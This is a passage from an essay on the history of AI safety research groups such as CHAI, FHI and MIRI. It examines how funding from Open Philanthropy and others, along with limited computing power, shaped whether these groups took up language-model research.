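None of these grants specified work on language models. Open Philanthropy helped launch CHAI to establish AI safety as a research field and make it easier for researchers to learn about it. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates the large renewal to January 2021, about seven months after GPT-3's release. The renewal's stated purpose was research and training on the risks of advanced AI, which could cover nearly anything CHAI wanted to do. It raised direct funding from about \$1.1 million to \$2.4 million a year.

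CHAI depended heavily on Open Philanthropy. According to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, by June 2022 it had received over \$17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, almost \$780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and more than \$120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy gave about 95% of this money. Its three direct grants now total \$17.7 million because it revised the amount of the 2021 grant in April 2024. If the earlier total counted only direct grants, the revision added roughly \$600,000.

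Individual researchers also had other funding. The AssistanceZero project used Open Philanthropy's grant to CHAI and a National Science Foundation grant to Dragan, and two of the students had their own fellowships. Students whose funding doesn't depend on the centre can more easily choose topics the director dislikes, and Russell's dislike of language models evidently did not stop his students from working on them.

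The terms of FHI's funding affected what its researchers studied. Between 2005 and 2016, 60% of its money came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. Sandberg recalls that in the early years researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. The Amlin project asked whether insurers create a shared risk by all relying on the same few models of catastrophes. The work was useful but, Sandberg admits, not a natural fit. The 2018 grant removed this pressure, and staff set up groups on whatever they thought most important, which for a few was language models. Funding reserved for experiments on language models might have led to more of these experiments, although the hiring freeze would still have made the money difficult to spend.

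A funder willing to pay BERI, an outside nonprofit, could help CHAI avoid much of the trouble that FHI had with Oxford in appointing or paying engineers. One of Open Philanthropy's grants to BERI paid for machine-learning researchers whom BERI hired itself, and Russell's assistant works at CHAI but is a BERI employee. CHAI also had engineers, and CHAI (2021) reported that two of them were leaving, one to study in Zurich and the other for Google Research.

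CHAI's five-year renewal should have run out around the beginning of 2026, and no successor seems to have been announced as of October. The most recent increase on record is in funding for interns, for which Open Philanthropy originally recommended \$500,000. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* shows that the amount had risen to \$1,050,000 by May 2025. This money pays for computing as well as stipends, but it is not tied to particular research.

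The same funder has since granted \$160 million to Resolution, a new organisation where several former MIRI theorists now work. That is about nine times the total of its three direct grants to CHAI. This is only one grant, but it suggests that donors may still be interested in an older group's questions even if they don't give that group more money.

### Did lack of computing power keep groups on their old course?

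Academics may have stayed with the older theory because they couldn't afford anything else. If so, we would expect groups that obtained computing power to have changed their plans, and groups without it to have avoided language models.

CHAI obtained some. Open Philanthropy paid for a cluster of its own, probably in February 2022, since the later grant for interns mentions support from that month. Suppose each chip cost \$25,000 with its share of the server. The whole grant would then have bought at most 45 chips. With 80 gigabytes each, they could just about have fine-tuned a model of GPT-3's size. Training one from scratch is another matter. GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and if each chip managed $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the cluster would have needed

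$$\frac{3 \times 10^{23}}{45 \times 1.2 \times 10^{14}} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 21 months with nobody else using it. CHAI could therefore study large models that others had made but couldn't realistically make its own. Its agenda in May 2023 still didn't include language models. The cluster may have helped with the experiments that followed, but having it did not make the centre rewrite its plans.

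Some groups needed little computing power to adapt. FHI's experiments on truthfulness and confidence needed no computing cluster, so its other researchers could have done similar work if they had wanted to. The Cambridge researchers who built general scales for testing AI also had little need to train large models, because they used a commercial model to rate the questions. GovAI changed its subject more completely than either group, and it mostly needed people who understood companies and governments.

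Several groups that kept their research agendas would not have used more computing power. Philosophers at GPI were working out what we owe to future generations, and MIRI's theorists were trying to define what it means for an agent to trust its successor. MIRI did plan to retrain a large model in its Visible Thoughts Project, but the project ran into difficulty at an earlier stage, when it needed people to write the stories.

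The explanation fits particular projects better. AssistanceZero's designers wanted to improve chatbots but tested their idea on building houses in Minecraft. Thornley wanted language models and other advanced systems to accept shutdown, but he and his colleagues tested their training method on simple agents in grid worlds. The explanation is incomplete in both cases, since a small world also lets researchers know exactly what the right answer is. They can't look up a real user's $\theta$ to check whether the assistant has guessed it.

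Computing power also affected who could act on a finding. Lin and colleagues, working at Oxford, could measure language models' false answers through another organization's interface, but companies built the largest of the models that soon scored higher on TruthfulQA.
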